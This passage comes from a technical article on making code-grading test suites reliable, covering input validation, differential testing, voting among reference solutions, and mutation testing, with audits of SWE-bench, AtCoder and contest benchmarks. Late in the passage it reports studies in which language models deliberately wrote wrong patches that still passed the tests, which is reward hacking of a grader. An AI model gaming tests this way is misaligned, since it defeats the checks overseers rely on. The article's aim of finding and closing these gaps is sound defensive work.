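| CodeContests+ with CodeHacker's inputs | 100% | 96% / 96% | 96% / 96% |

The 96% detection rate is probably too optimistic for new programs. It appears to have been computed on a set that includes the submissions CodeHacker set out to break, so it partly measures how well the inputs catch the programs they were made for. HardTests' low detection rate may also reflect the choice of programs. The programs were contest submissions, for which He and colleagues had already found a smaller benefit than for programs written by language models.

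### What changed in training

Three of these projects trained a model with the new tests as the reward and compared it with a model trained on older tests. The scores are percentages of problems solved on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated collection of contest problems.

| New tests (old tests) | Model | Old tests | New tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ (CodeContests) | Qwen2.5-32B | 95.8 easy, 78.6 medium, 32.9 hard | 96.5 easy, 81.2 medium, 34.0 hard |
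| HardTests (TACO) | Qwen3-4B | 37.0 in one attempt, 57.1 in ten | 39.4 in one attempt, 64.8 in ten |
| CodeContests+ with CodeHacker's inputs (CodeContests+) | Qwen3-4B | 43.9 | 46.7 |

The stronger tests gave better results in every comparison, but most of the differences are small. The 2.8-point gain in the last row is 8 more problems out of 287. The HardTests comparison used only 105 problems, and its largest difference, with ten attempts, is also 8 problems. Each result appears to rest on a single training run per suite, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

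The TACO result is still a useful warning because training on TACO's tests left the model slightly worse than before, when it solved 38.5% of the problems in one attempt. The tests accepted wrong programs but also rejected many correct ones, and the experiment cannot separate the damage caused by each.

### Which inputs, and how many?

A strong suite needs several kinds of input, because each tends to expose different faults. The second-largest task again provides examples.

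| Kind of input | Example | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Five random digits | Mistakes that affect many inputs |
| Boundary | `[-1,-2]`, a shortest legal list, with negative numbers | A program that starts its search for the largest value at 0 |
| Adversarial | `[3,3,1]` | A particular suspected mistake, here ignoring the word "distinct" |
| Size stress | A million different numbers | A program that compares each number with every distinct number found so far |

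The size-stress example has to contain many different numbers. A list of a million single digits is just as long, but it has at most ten distinct values, so the slow program would finish quickly.

How tests are generated matters more than how many there are. If each random input exposes a fault with probability p, then n independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The program `sorted(xs)[-2]` fails when the largest value occurs more than once, which happens in 23% of legal lists of five random digits. Twenty random lists of this kind all miss the fault only about 0.5% of the time. If the five numbers range from 1 to 1,000,000, the share falls to about 2.5 lists in a million, and 1,000 random lists all miss the fault more than 99% of the time. Repeating a random item in a five-item list, as EvalPlus might, duplicates the largest value one time in five.

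Results for contest problems suggest the same. The smallest version of CodeContests+ has 25 tests per problem, a quarter as many as CodeContests, yet over 80% more of its problems did well on both detection and acceptance. Running the same generators with new random seeds to reach 98 tests per problem increased that difference only to nearly 100%.

In *CodeContests-O*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) run each new set of tests on programs already known to be right or wrong, show a language model the errors, and have it revise the test generator. They stop when the suite accepts enough of the correct programs and rejects enough of the wrong ones, or after a fixed number of rounds. The final suites average 40 tests per problem, accept 89% of correct programs and reject 91% of wrong ones. They also report a 9.52% improvement on LiveCodeBench from training a 7B model with these tests.

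These rates have the same weakness as CodeHacker's, since the programs that guided the revisions seem to be part of the pool used for the final measurement. A builder can avoid this by reserving some known wrong programs, preferably from a different model, and never using them to design inputs. The builder can stop adding inputs when new ones no longer expose more of the reserved programs.

### Signs of bad inputs

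The clearest sign of illegal inputs is that correct programs fail. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a standard fuzzer, which feeds random and unexpected data to a program to find crashes, produced many illegal inputs. The resulting tests accepted only 30% of correct programs, compared with 87% for HardTests. Illegal inputs can also make a test suite look stronger than it is, as `[4,4]` did above. When Shi and colleagues corrected the validators of CodeContests+ and removed the inputs that no longer passed, the suite's detection rate on problems with custom checkers fell slightly, from 82.18% to 82.08%.

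A builder can detect redundant inputs by deleting tests and measuring how little the results change. When He et al. removed a random 60% of the official tests for a set of AtCoder problems, precision fell by only 0.63%. The same cut to HardTests lowered precision by 5.94%. Redundant tests waste computing time but do not cause wrong verdicts. However, a builder may mistake a large number of tests for proof of a strong suite.

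Timeouts need more care, because a timeout may be due more to the computer than to the program. If the task states no time limit, a timeout alone does not show that a program is wrong. In one tree problem, HardTests rejected three slow programs as intended, but also rejected the only correct program because the time limit was too tight. A suite should therefore record timeouts separately from wrong outputs and crashes, and the builder should time the reference solution on the same machine before setting a limit. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) generates one set of inputs to check correctness and a separate set of larger inputs to measure speed.

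## Getting the expected outputs from reference solutions

A test needs an expected output as well as an input. Most of the suites described above get their expected outputs by running one trusted program, so any mistake in that program becomes a mistake in the grader. A builder can reduce this risk by comparing the outputs of several programs, or by checking the answer with a slower and simpler one.

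### Differential testing

All of these are forms of differential testing, which *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes using work on C compilers at the computer company DIGITAL. Developers there generated random C programs, ran each through several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's result differed from the others, that was a possible bug. The developers didn't have to work out the right results in advance, so they could run millions of tests and examine only the few that produced a difference.

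A difference in output does not show which program is wrong. Most of the bugs DIGITAL found were in the compilers it used for comparison, not in its own. Sometimes neither program is wrong, because the C standard leaves the result of some operations undefined, such as shifting a 32-bit number by 40 places, and correct compilers can then give different results. When a test produced a difference, the developers reran it with added checks for such operations, which served as an input validator, and discarded the test if a check failed.

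McKeeman also suggested letting the majority decide when several compilers compete. The developers of an outvoted compiler could then either fix the bug or prove the majority wrong.

### One solution, several, or brute force

To grade a model's program, a builder has to choose what to compare it with. Suppose three people wrote solutions to the second-largest task. Program A is the correct `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`. Program B is `sorted(xs)[-2]`, written by someone who overlooked the word "distinct". Program C goes through the list once, tracking the two largest distinct values so far, but it starts both at 0, so it can fail on negative numbers.

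| Input | A | B | C | Majority | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[5,1,4]` | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| `[3,3,1]` | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `[-1,-2]` | −2 | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| `[-1,-1,-2]` | −2 | −1 | 0 | none | −2 |

With a single reference, the expected outputs depend on which program the builder picks. If the builder picks B, the test on `[3,3,1]` rejects every correct program. Experienced problem setters also write faulty solutions. After someone reported an error in a problem writer's solution, the Japanese contest site AtCoder confirmed in its *Clarifications* that the outputs of three testers' programs were correct. The error had not affected the contest's tests, but AtCoder apologized that those tests were weak.

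The majority output is right for three of the four lists, even though two of the three programs have bugs, because the bugs mostly affect different inputs. On `[-1,-1,-2]`, both bugs appear, and there is no majority.

The inputs on which references disagree can be the most useful ones in the suite, so it is better to investigate them than to drop them. In this example, keeping only the tests on which all the references agree would leave just `[5,1,4]`, which exposes neither bug.

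A brute-force program can settle these cases. It follows the definition as directly as possible and ignores speed:

```python
def brute(xs):
    for x in xs:
        if len({y for y in xs if y > x}) == 1:
            return x
```

The brute-force program returns the value that has exactly one distinct larger value in the list. On `[-1,-1,-2]` it returns −2. It is practical only for short lists, because a list of a million different numbers could need a trillion comparisons. But a builder can run it and program A on all 111,060 legal lists of two to five digits and, if they agree, use program A for the long lists. Program A could still have a fault that appears only on long lists, and ruling that out would take a proof that the two programs agree on all inputs. Brute force also doesn't protect against misreading the task.

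### An audit of AtCoder's accepted programs

*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie et al., 2026) combined these methods to look for wrong programs that AtCoder had accepted. It used up to 200 accepted C++ submissions for each of 106 medium-difficulty problems, 20,375 in total.

For each problem, a coding agent saw only the problem statement and one accepted solution, not the official tests or the submissions under audit. The agent wrote up to 50 inputs meant to expose as many kinds of mistake as possible. The expected output for each input was the majority output of eight accepted solutions, including the one the agent had seen. The researchers flagged any submission that gave a different output or crashed, and used brute-force programs to settle disputes about the expected output. Finally, a validator that a language model had written from the problem statement alone had to confirm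 that the input was legal.

The main results come from one agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4.

| Step | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Wrong output or crash on the agent's tests but not on the official tests | 746 |
| Official tests had caught the program as too slow | −10 |
| Failure did not recur reliably | −7 |
| The reference, not the submission, was the outlier | −125 |
| Difference due only to rounding | −15 |
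| Confirmed wrong | 589 |

The 589 confirmed submissions are 2.9% of the sample and cover 74 of the 106 problems. 545 of the submissions gave a wrong answer and 44 crashed. One submission, for a problem about repeated pieces of text, returned 0 instead of 1 for the string `aa` because it never counted a repeat that appeared only in the first row of its table.

To check the expected outputs in the audit, Xie and colleagues ran a sample of 80 accepted submissions on the inputs in question. In 125 cases, most of the sample agreed with the flagged submission and not with the reference, so the flag was withdrawn. All but two of these cases came from a single problem with a bad reference, and repeating the vote on that problem with the full pool of 200 submissions gave the same result. Without this check, 125 of 714 findings, or 18%, would have been false positives.

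Xie and colleagues repeated the scoring with fewer than eight reference solutions. One recovered 92.5% of the 589 findings, and three recovered all of them. They conclude that eight were more than they needed. However, this test only includes findings that had already survived every check, so it doesn't measure how many false flags a smaller group would raise. Even eight were not enough to prevent the 123 false flags on one problem.

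A vote among accepted programs can also miss bugs. All of them passed the same official tests, so a bug that those tests miss could be common among them, and the vote would then clear every program with that bug. As a further check, a language model wrote new solutions without seeing the expected outputs. The check contradicted none of the expected outputs behind the 589 findings. On one problem, though, the model's solution was based on the same misreading of the statement as the buggy submissions, and it took brute force to show that it was wrong.

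The researchers repeated the audit with four other agents. Each of the five agents confirmed between 514 and 597 wrong submissions, and together they confirmed 906, or 4.4% of the sample. So a builder who picked one of these accepted programs at random as the only reference would have at least a 4% chance of picking a wrong one.

In the five-agent audit, the researchers kept 906 flagged submissions and dropped 1,094 because every input that had made them fail was illegal. Without validators, over half of the findings would have had no valid evidence. Some of the dropped programs may still be wrong, but nobody generated new inputs to test them, so 906 is a minimum. One of the researchers checked a sample of 203 findings by hand and overturned none.

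These percentages apply to the sample, not to AtCoder as a whole. They are also not evidence that the agents' tests are better than the official ones. The official tests rejected 1,136 wrong submissions that Codex's tests missed, and the two suites work best together.

### Why agreement is not proof

Voting works very well if programs fail independently. Suppose three references are each wrong on 1% of inputs. If their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong at once on only about 0.03% of inputs. If they always fail on the same inputs, the figure stays at 1%, the same as with a single reference.

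Engineers had proposed running several versions of safety-critical software side by side and trusting the majority. Some also proposed testing such software by treating an output as correct whenever two versions agree. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

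Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared their outputs with those of a 28th version, which they called the gold program and had tested heavily in an earlier project.

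Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on only about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Programmers at both universities made some of the same mistakes. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had debugged.

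Programs that fail the same test may give different wrong outputs, and a vote picks a wrong output only if enough programs agree on it. This gives some protection when the output is a long list of numbers, but not when it is yes or no, because all wrong answers are then the same.

Some supporters of multi-version software criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment forty years after the original with AI agents as the programmers and got a similar result. They counted 429 tests on which at least two of the 48 programs failed, compared with about 115 expected by chance. They traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

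Voting still helped a good deal. The average program failed 387 of the million tests, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. A vote among three programs can therefore remove about two-thirds of the wrong expected outputs from a test suite, but the remaining third will look as well supported as the right ones.

The benefit of majority voting depends on which models wrote the programs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write solutions to 224 contest-style problems. A majority vote among five programs raised the share that passed every test from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than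 30% of the possible gain, so sampling the same model many times is a poor way to build a reference.

Xie and colleagues saw the same weakness in a second experiment, on 41 recent Codeforces problems. Three accepted human solutions supplied the expected outputs. As a check, the researchers also ran programs written by language models that had passed the sample tests. On 15 of 1,795 inputs, more of these programs agreed on some other answer than on the human one. The researchers judged the human answer right in all 15 cases. They confirmed 13 by brute force, but the other two inputs were too large for that method.

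### Several right answers, rounding and unstable outputs

Some problems have more than one right answer. Suppose the second-largest task asked for the value's position instead of the value itself. In `[5,4,1,4]`, positions 2 and 4 are both correct, so two correct programs might return different answers. A vote would reject the less common one. A checker would test whether the returned position holds the right value, which the reference solution still supplies.

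Xie and colleagues left out such problems, including 7 of the 48 they had collected from Codeforces, so their results don't show how well the method would work on problems of this kind.

Decimal numbers cause false differences as well. Python computes 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, not 0.3. McKeeman dealt with this by printing only a few significant digits, but two nearly equal numbers can still round to different values. To two significant digits, 0.1449 becomes 0.14 and 0.1451 becomes 0.15. It is safer to subtract one number from the other and accept any difference below a limit, ideally one given in the problem statement. If the limit is too large, the comparison will accept wrong answers.

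A tolerance on the output doesn't help if rounding changes a yes-or-no decision inside the program. Knight and Leveson tried to prevent this by giving every programmer the same function for comparing numbers with limited precision. But four of them used it to compare the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The cosines of 0 and 0.001 radians differ by only 0.0000005, so a limited-precision comparison can treat the two angles as equal.

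Finally, a program may give different outputs for the same input, for example if it uses random numbers or the current time. Xie and colleagues reran each failing submission three times and kept only failures that recurred each time. This avoids wrongly reporting bugs but can also discard real ones. One of the student programs in the 1986 experiment sometimes failed to set its result and returned whatever was in memory, which was acceptable on some calls and not on others. A builder should drop an unstable reference, but should look more closely at an unstable submission if the task requires a single definite answer.

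### Patches: different or wrong?

A repository task usually has only one accepted solution, the gold patch. Differential testing then means running two versions of the same software on the same input. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, reports that Google's engineers also use it this way. But two good fixes can behave differently wherever the issue description leaves room for choice.

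*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) studied this with a tool called PatchDiff. It finds functions whose behaviour the patches may affect and gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code. The model writes tests that should pass with one patch and fail with the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times with each patch, and keeps it only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other. This removes most unstable tests but not all, because a test that fails at random 5% of the time has a 36% chance of passing 20 times in a row.

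The researchers examined 877 patches from three agents, all of which had passed SWE-bench Verified.

| Finding | Patches | Share of 877 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the project's own wider test suite | 68 | 7.8% |
| Behaved differently from the gold patch on a new test | 260 | 29.6% |
| Wrong, by extrapolation from a sample | about 97 | about 11% |

Catching the 68 failures required no new tests. These patches broke behavior that the project's other test files already covered, but SWE-bench does not run those files.

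The 29.6% and the 11% are easy to confuse. The 29.6% is the share of passing patches for which PatchDiff found any difference in behaviour, which is how *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) reports it. It is not an error rate. To estimate how many patches were wrong, Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

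One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. When a certain setting was off, SymPy failed to create ordinary points because its check for imaginary coordinates wrongly rejected them. The gold patch fixed the check. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, so SymPy would also accept points that did have imaginary coordinates.

In one undecided case, saving a figure to a file in the plotting library Matplotlib caused an error. Both patches fixed the error, but after the figure was reloaded, the object that draws it was available only with the gold patch. The issue description did not specify which behavior was correct. Of the four correct patches, two had failed tests that used illegal inputs, and two differed from the gold patch only because the developers had also changed something unrelated to the issue.

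The 11% comes from applying the rate of 22 in 77 to all 260 patches, which gives 74, and adding 23 patches outside the 260 that had failed the wider test suite. It therefore counts none of the undecided patches as wrong. If all of them were wrong, the figure would be 31%. The paper also gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points for its sample, which would put the 11% estimate anywhere from 8% to 14%.

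If a builder treats every difference from the gold patch's behaviour as an error, the tests will require the patch's incidental choices. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added tests to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and manual inspection found that the tests for 53 of those tasks depended on behaviour specific to the gold patch.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sensibly proposes treating a difference as strong evidence of an error if the input is legal and the task's requirements determine the right behaviour. If either is in doubt, the difference is only a reason to look more closely, and the reviewer should be free to record the result as "uncertain".

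## Testing the test suite with deliberately wrong programs

A test suite can miss mistakes even if every input is legal and every expected output is correct. A builder can estimate how many it misses by running it on programs known to be wrong and counting those that pass.

### Mutation score

The simplest way to get wrong programs is to make small changes to a correct one. Each altered version is a mutant. A suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it, and a mutant that passes every test survives. The reference solution to the second-largest task, `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, has these four mutants, among others:

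| Mutant | What it returns | Three original tests | With `[3,3,1]` added |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sorted(set(xs))[-1]` | The largest value | Killed | Killed |
| `sorted(set(xs))[1]` | The second-smallest distinct value | Killed | Killed |
| `sorted(xs)[-2]` | The second-largest item, counting repeats | Survives | Killed |
| `sorted(set(xs))[len(set(xs))-2]` | The same as the reference | Left out | Left out |

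Only the test `[7,9]` kills the second mutant. The other two lists have three values each, and the second-smallest of three values is also the second-largest.

The last mutant is an equivalent mutant, which means that it gives the same output as the reference on every legal input. It isn't wrong, so the suite should accept it, and the score leaves it out:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{killed mutants}}{\text{all mutants} - \text{equivalent mutants}}$$

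The three original tests catch two of the three mutants, and adding `[3,3,1]` catches the third. The mutant that the original tests missed also shows the builder what kind of input they lacked.

Recognizing equivalent mutants is difficult. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, explain why no automatic method can always produce tests that kill every non-equivalent mutant. If one existed, running two programs on its tests would show whether they are equivalent, and no algorithm can decide that for programs in general. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, leave equivalent mutants in the count because they consider the number negligible, but Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, cite estimates of 5–20%. If 10% of the mutants are equivalent and stay in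 the count, even a suite that kills all the others scores only 90%.

Mutation testing goes back to DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), who observed in *Hints on Test Data Selection* that tests that uncover simple errors often also uncover much more complex ones. They called this the coupling effect. The method also relies on what Budd and colleagues call the "competent programmer hypothesis", that a competent programmer's program is either correct or close to a correct one.

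They also proved a form of the coupling effect for decision tables, lists of rules for what to do under different yes-or-no conditions. Under certain assumptions, tests that kill every mutant with one changed entry also expose every other wrong table with the same conditions and actions. For a table with 20 conditions and 10 rules, this takes at most 400 tests out of about a million possible inputs. One assumption is that no two rules have the same set of actions, and Budd and colleagues show by counterexample that the result can fail without it. For ordinary programs, the coupling effect is only a tendency.

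A perfect score doesn't guarantee a good suite. The four-test suite kills all three non-equivalent mutants, but it accepts program C from the previous section, which starts its search at 0 and fails on `[-1,-2]`. Program C uses a different algorithm from the reference, so no small change to the reference would produce it. A much worse suite can also get a perfect score. The test `[3,3,1]` kills all three mutants by itself, but a suite with only that test would accept a program that returns `min(xs)`.

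### Do coverage and mutation scores predict real bugs?

A more common measure of a test suite is coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. Measuring it takes little computation and requires no wrong programs.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) compares both measures with how well the suites detect real bugs. Eleven language models, two of them run in two modes for a total of 13 settings, wrote about 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods that had once contained a bug. They wrote some suites for each method from the corrected code and others from the buggy code. A suite detected the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the corrected version and failed on the buggy one. The table covers the suites written from the corrected code. It gives the correlation across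 the 13 settings between the average score on each measure and the share of bugs detected.

| Measure | Suites of any size | Ten tests each | Three tests each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage (similar to line coverage) | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Branch coverage | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Mutation score | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

Mutation score predicted bug detection better than statement coverage did, but no better than branch coverage. With only 13 data points, small differences between these numbers mean little.

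Two earlier studies, mostly of human-written tests, found that such correlations largely disappear among suites of the same size. Zhao and colleagues found little sign of this when they compared models, but all the correlations were weak within any one model. Those comparisons were between groups of different methods, not two suites for the same method, so they don't show whether raising a particular suite's mutation score helps it catch more bugs.

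The results were also much worse when the models saw the buggy code. In one example, a Java method should treat two pieces of text as equal if their contents match, even if Java stores them as different types. The buggy version returned "false" for such a pair, and the model wrote a test that required "false". When the models saw buggy code, coverage correlated only weakly with bug detection. Mutation testing doesn't apply here because it starts from a program that passes all the tests, so mutation scores are useful only to a builder who already has a reliable reference solution.

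### Wrong programs written by language models

Traditional tools create mutants by fixed rules, such as replacing `>` with `>=`. A language model can introduce more varied bugs and search for ones that the existing tests miss.

Kiele and colleagues gave a model the problem statement, the reference solution and the original tests for each task in HumanEval and MBPP. They asked it for a mutant, meaning a program that passes those tests but is wrong on other legal inputs. They then ran each mutant on the much larger EvalPlus test suites. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the five models they tried, the table shows the share of mutants that passed the original tests but failed an EvalPlus test.

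| Source of mutants | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based tool | 4.4% | 5.7% |
| Model that did not see the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Model that saw the tests | 87.8% | 79.1% |

With feedback and up to three attempts per task, the model deliberately wrote wrong programs that passed the original test suites for as many as 163 of the 164 HumanEval tasks. This doesn't show how often a model would write such a program by accident.

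EvalPlus also missed some mistakes. In the single-attempt experiment, 65 of the mutants written with the tests in view passed both suites. One of the researchers read them and classed 49 as real bugs, 9 as equivalent and 7 as ambiguous because the task was unclear. For example, EvalPlus has no test with an empty search string for a task that involves counting how often one string occurs in another. The 49 bugs were each in a different task, out of 542, so even a suite with hundreds of tests per task can have gaps.

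Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, looked for similar gaps in SWE-bench Verified. Their tool, PROBE, makes altered versions of the gold patch and runs the benchmark's tests on them. Versions made by rule-based changes passed the tests for 50 of the 500 tasks, and versions made by a language model passed for 380. In total, 385 tasks (77%) had at least one altered version that passed. This may be an overestimate, because software and a language model, rather than people, screened out versions that behave the same as the gold patch.

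The researchers then studied a sample of 77 tasks to see why the altered patches had survived. In 56% of them, the tests tried too few inputs, and in 19% they never ran part of the changed code. In another 17%, the tests ran the code but did not check the result closely enough, a gap that coverage can't reveal. For example, a fix to the web framework Django was supposed to make a loop return page objects. The test converted the results to a list and compared only the contents, so it also accepted a patch that returned plain lists.

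PROBE wrote 1,014 new tests for 211 tasks, using the wrong programs that passed the existing tests. On patches from ten leading agents, the new tests rejected 329 that had passed the benchmark, or about 8.5% of the passes. The researchers inspected 66 of these and judged them wrong, though they also mention one ambiguous case. UTBoost, the earlier tool for adding tests, rejected 129 patches from the same agents, and only 14 patches failed both sets of tests.

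*SWE-ABS* also adds tests to SWE-bench Verified, in two stages. In the first, a language model writes extra tests for each task. A program then identifies the lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, and the model adds tests for any of those lines that the existing tests do not run. In the second stage, the model writes mutants of the gold patch that pass the original tests. Three language models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it is equivalent to the gold patch. If a non-equivalent mutant still passes, the model writes a test to reject it. If an equivalent one fails, the model loosens the tests that rejected it.

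| Tests added | Tasks where they rejected a passing patch | Average drop in agents' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Extra tests only | 190 | 10.3 points |
| Plus tests for lines that had not run | 198 | 11.3 points |
| Plus tests based on mutants | 251 | 14.6 points |

Most of the effect came from simply asking for more tests. Mutants also added a good deal, but aiming for better coverage added little.

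The full set rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from 30 agents, or 19.78%. *SWE-ABS* calls them all incorrect, but some rejections are debatable. In one Django task, 25 patches fail a new test because they don't convert a database password to text. The original test used only text passwords, and the issue, as the paper summarizes it, mentions no other kind. Leaving out the 53 tasks whose new tests at first depended on details of the gold patch lowers the total to 1,683 patches, or 15%. PROBE's 8.5% is closer to the 7.6% that Yao and colleagues found on the same benchmark, and is probably a better estimate of how many passing patches are wrong.

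A model can also write wrong programs by starting from the requirements instead of the code. *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of large software changes, has a model alter one part of the written proposal, for example by giving an option the wrong default value, and then change the reference solution to match. Language models and human experts review the resulting mutants and keep those whose behavior differs from the original solution's. The benchmark's original tests killed 1,031 of 1,688 mutants (61%), and an expanded suite killed 1,620 (96%). The same mutants had been used to find the gaps in the original tests, so the expanded suite may catch less than 96% of other mistakes.

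### Mutants or real mistakes?

Programs that a contest site has rejected are an alternative to mutants. They contain real mistakes, and the site has already judged them incorrect, so the builder doesn't have to rule out programs equivalent to a correct one. *AutoCode* used 195,988 contest submissions, half of them incorrect, to measure how well its tests work.

*AutoCode* uses mutants to choose an interactor, the program that exchanges messages with a submitted solution in some contest problems and decides whether the solution has succeeded. A language model writes three candidate interactors and several mutants of the reference solution. *AutoCode* then chooses the interactor that accepts the reference and rejects the most mutants.

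Rejected submissions have drawbacks too. Most repository tasks have no large collection of them, and the official tests that judged them can be wrong. People also make different mistakes from language models, whose wrong programs are more often too slow, as He and colleagues found.

Mutants can be made for any task with a reference solution, but they may not resemble real bugs. Wang, Deng and colleagues studied this with 1,991 real Java bugs by checking whether the tests that expose a bug also detect the mutants made for it. An older language-model method had a detection rate of 32%. Their method, which showed the model similar real bugs and trained it on realistic mutants, reached 93%. Even then, the tests that failed on a mutant often differed from those that failed on the real bug. The average overlap was 0.38, on a scale where 1 means that exactly the same tests fail.

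A mutation score can't be converted into a false positive rate. A suite that kills 90% of mutants may accept more or less than 10% of a model's wrong programs, because the model makes some mistakes much more often than others. To estimate the false positive rate, the builder needs a sample of wrong programs from the model under evaluation. Mutants are more useful for finding gaps in the suite before that sample exists. The small overlap between PROBE and UTBoost, which looks for gaps using agents' own patches, is a reason to use both mutants and model-written programs.

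### What a weak suite allows and what models do

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) shows that two measures of a test suite's weakness can differ widely: the share of tasks whose tests would accept a deliberately wrong patch, and the share of rewarded patches that are wrong.

For 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Rajan had language models try to write patches that passed the tests without fixing the issue. Rajan counted a task if at least one passing patch behaved differently from the gold patch.

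| Model writing the patches | Any difference from the gold patch | Difference on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% of tasks | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |

The tests were the same in both rows, so the result depends heavily on the model. It also depends on the model's input, which here included the tests and the beginning of the gold patch. Without the gold patch, Sonnet 5.5's figure fell to 32.0%.

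Some of the supposedly wrong patches were correct. When Sonnet 5.5 did not see the gold patch, 28 of its 91 passing patches matched it except for details such as spacing. A short correct fix may be the easiest way to pass the tests, or the model may have memorized it. An auditor therefore has to compare each patch with the gold patch before calling it wrong.

For the second measure, Rajan examined 873 patches from the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. All had passed their tests, and none was identical to the gold patch.

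| Finding | Patches | Share of 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Different result from the gold patch on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Different result on an input the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged wrong by a language model | 60 | 6.9% |

The reviewing model considered 91 of the 169 differences harmless, such as a different order or format, and 18 unclear. A second model was stricter, and at least one of the two models judged 10.5% of the patches wrong. No person checked these verdicts. The same method gave 5.4% for a second training set and 2.3% for a third.

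The definition of "wrong" matters even more on DeepSWE, where Yao and colleagues refuted 43.5% of the passing trials. Rajan ran 1,344 passing patches from a newer version of that benchmark, and 542 of them (40%) gave a different result from the reference solution on a requirement that the task states. But two language models agreed that only 47 of these were wrong, and a stricter review confirmed 12, or 0.9% of all the patches. Rajan notes that the two audits used different models, trials and rules, and calls the 0.9% a lower bound. Still, a gap this large suggests that we don't know DeepSWE's real error rate, and that people should review a sample of the differences.

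Rajan also applied mutation to graders that check scientific results instead of programs. The audit altered the reference solutions' outputs for 40 tasks, for example by adding noise or shuffling rows. The graders for five of the tasks accepted some clearly wrong outputs. Language models that had tried to get wrong answers past the same graders had missed all five weaknesses.

### Which new tests to keep

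Once a builder has found a wrong program that passes, the next step is to write a test that rejects it. A proposed test can fail to do so in several ways. Suppose the wrong program is `sorted(xs)[-2]`:

| Proposed test | Reference solution | Wrong program | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[2,8]`, expecting 2 | Passes | Passes | Discard: it adds nothing here |
| `[4,4]`, expecting `None` | Fails | Fails | Discard: it rejects the correct program |
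| `[3,3,1]`, expecting 3 | Fails | Passes | Discard: the expected output is wrong |
| `[3,3,1]`, expecting 1 | Passes | Fails | Keep |

A new test must pass on the reference solution, or gold patch, and fail on the wrong program. The builder should run both checks, because language models write some tests that reject the correct solution and some that accept the wrong program. In Rajan's audit, a model wrote tests to reject the wrong patches it had found. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the gold patch, 65 (61.9%) failed. Rajan traced six of these failures to ordinary bugs in the tests, such as a wrong import path or a check that required the opposite of the documented behaviour.

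Asking another model to judge the tests was a poor substitute for running them. Running the test gave a clear result for 61 of the judge's predictions that a test would reject a wrong patch. The judge was right in 31 of these cases. In 14 others the test failed on the gold patch, and in the remaining 16 it passed on both the gold patch and the wrong one. In one version of the experiment, the judge marked 7 of 8 weak tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

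A test can be unfair even if the reference solution passes it and the wrong program fails it. This would happen if the test on `[4,4]` expected an error instead of `None`. Because `[4,4]` is an illegal input, an input validator should discard the test.

PROBE adds a further check for tests that depend on how the gold patch is written. It rewrites the patch without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables, and discards any test that fails on the new version. It also uses a language model to look for tests tied to the implementation. Together, these checks removed 23% of the proposed tests. But the rewritten patch behaves the same as the original, so running tests on it can't reveal those that reject different but equally acceptable behaviour.

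## Finding strict tests that reject correct programs

Adding tests can make a suite worse, because a new test may reject correct programs as well as wrong ones that used to pass. A builder who only counts rejections can't tell the two apart.

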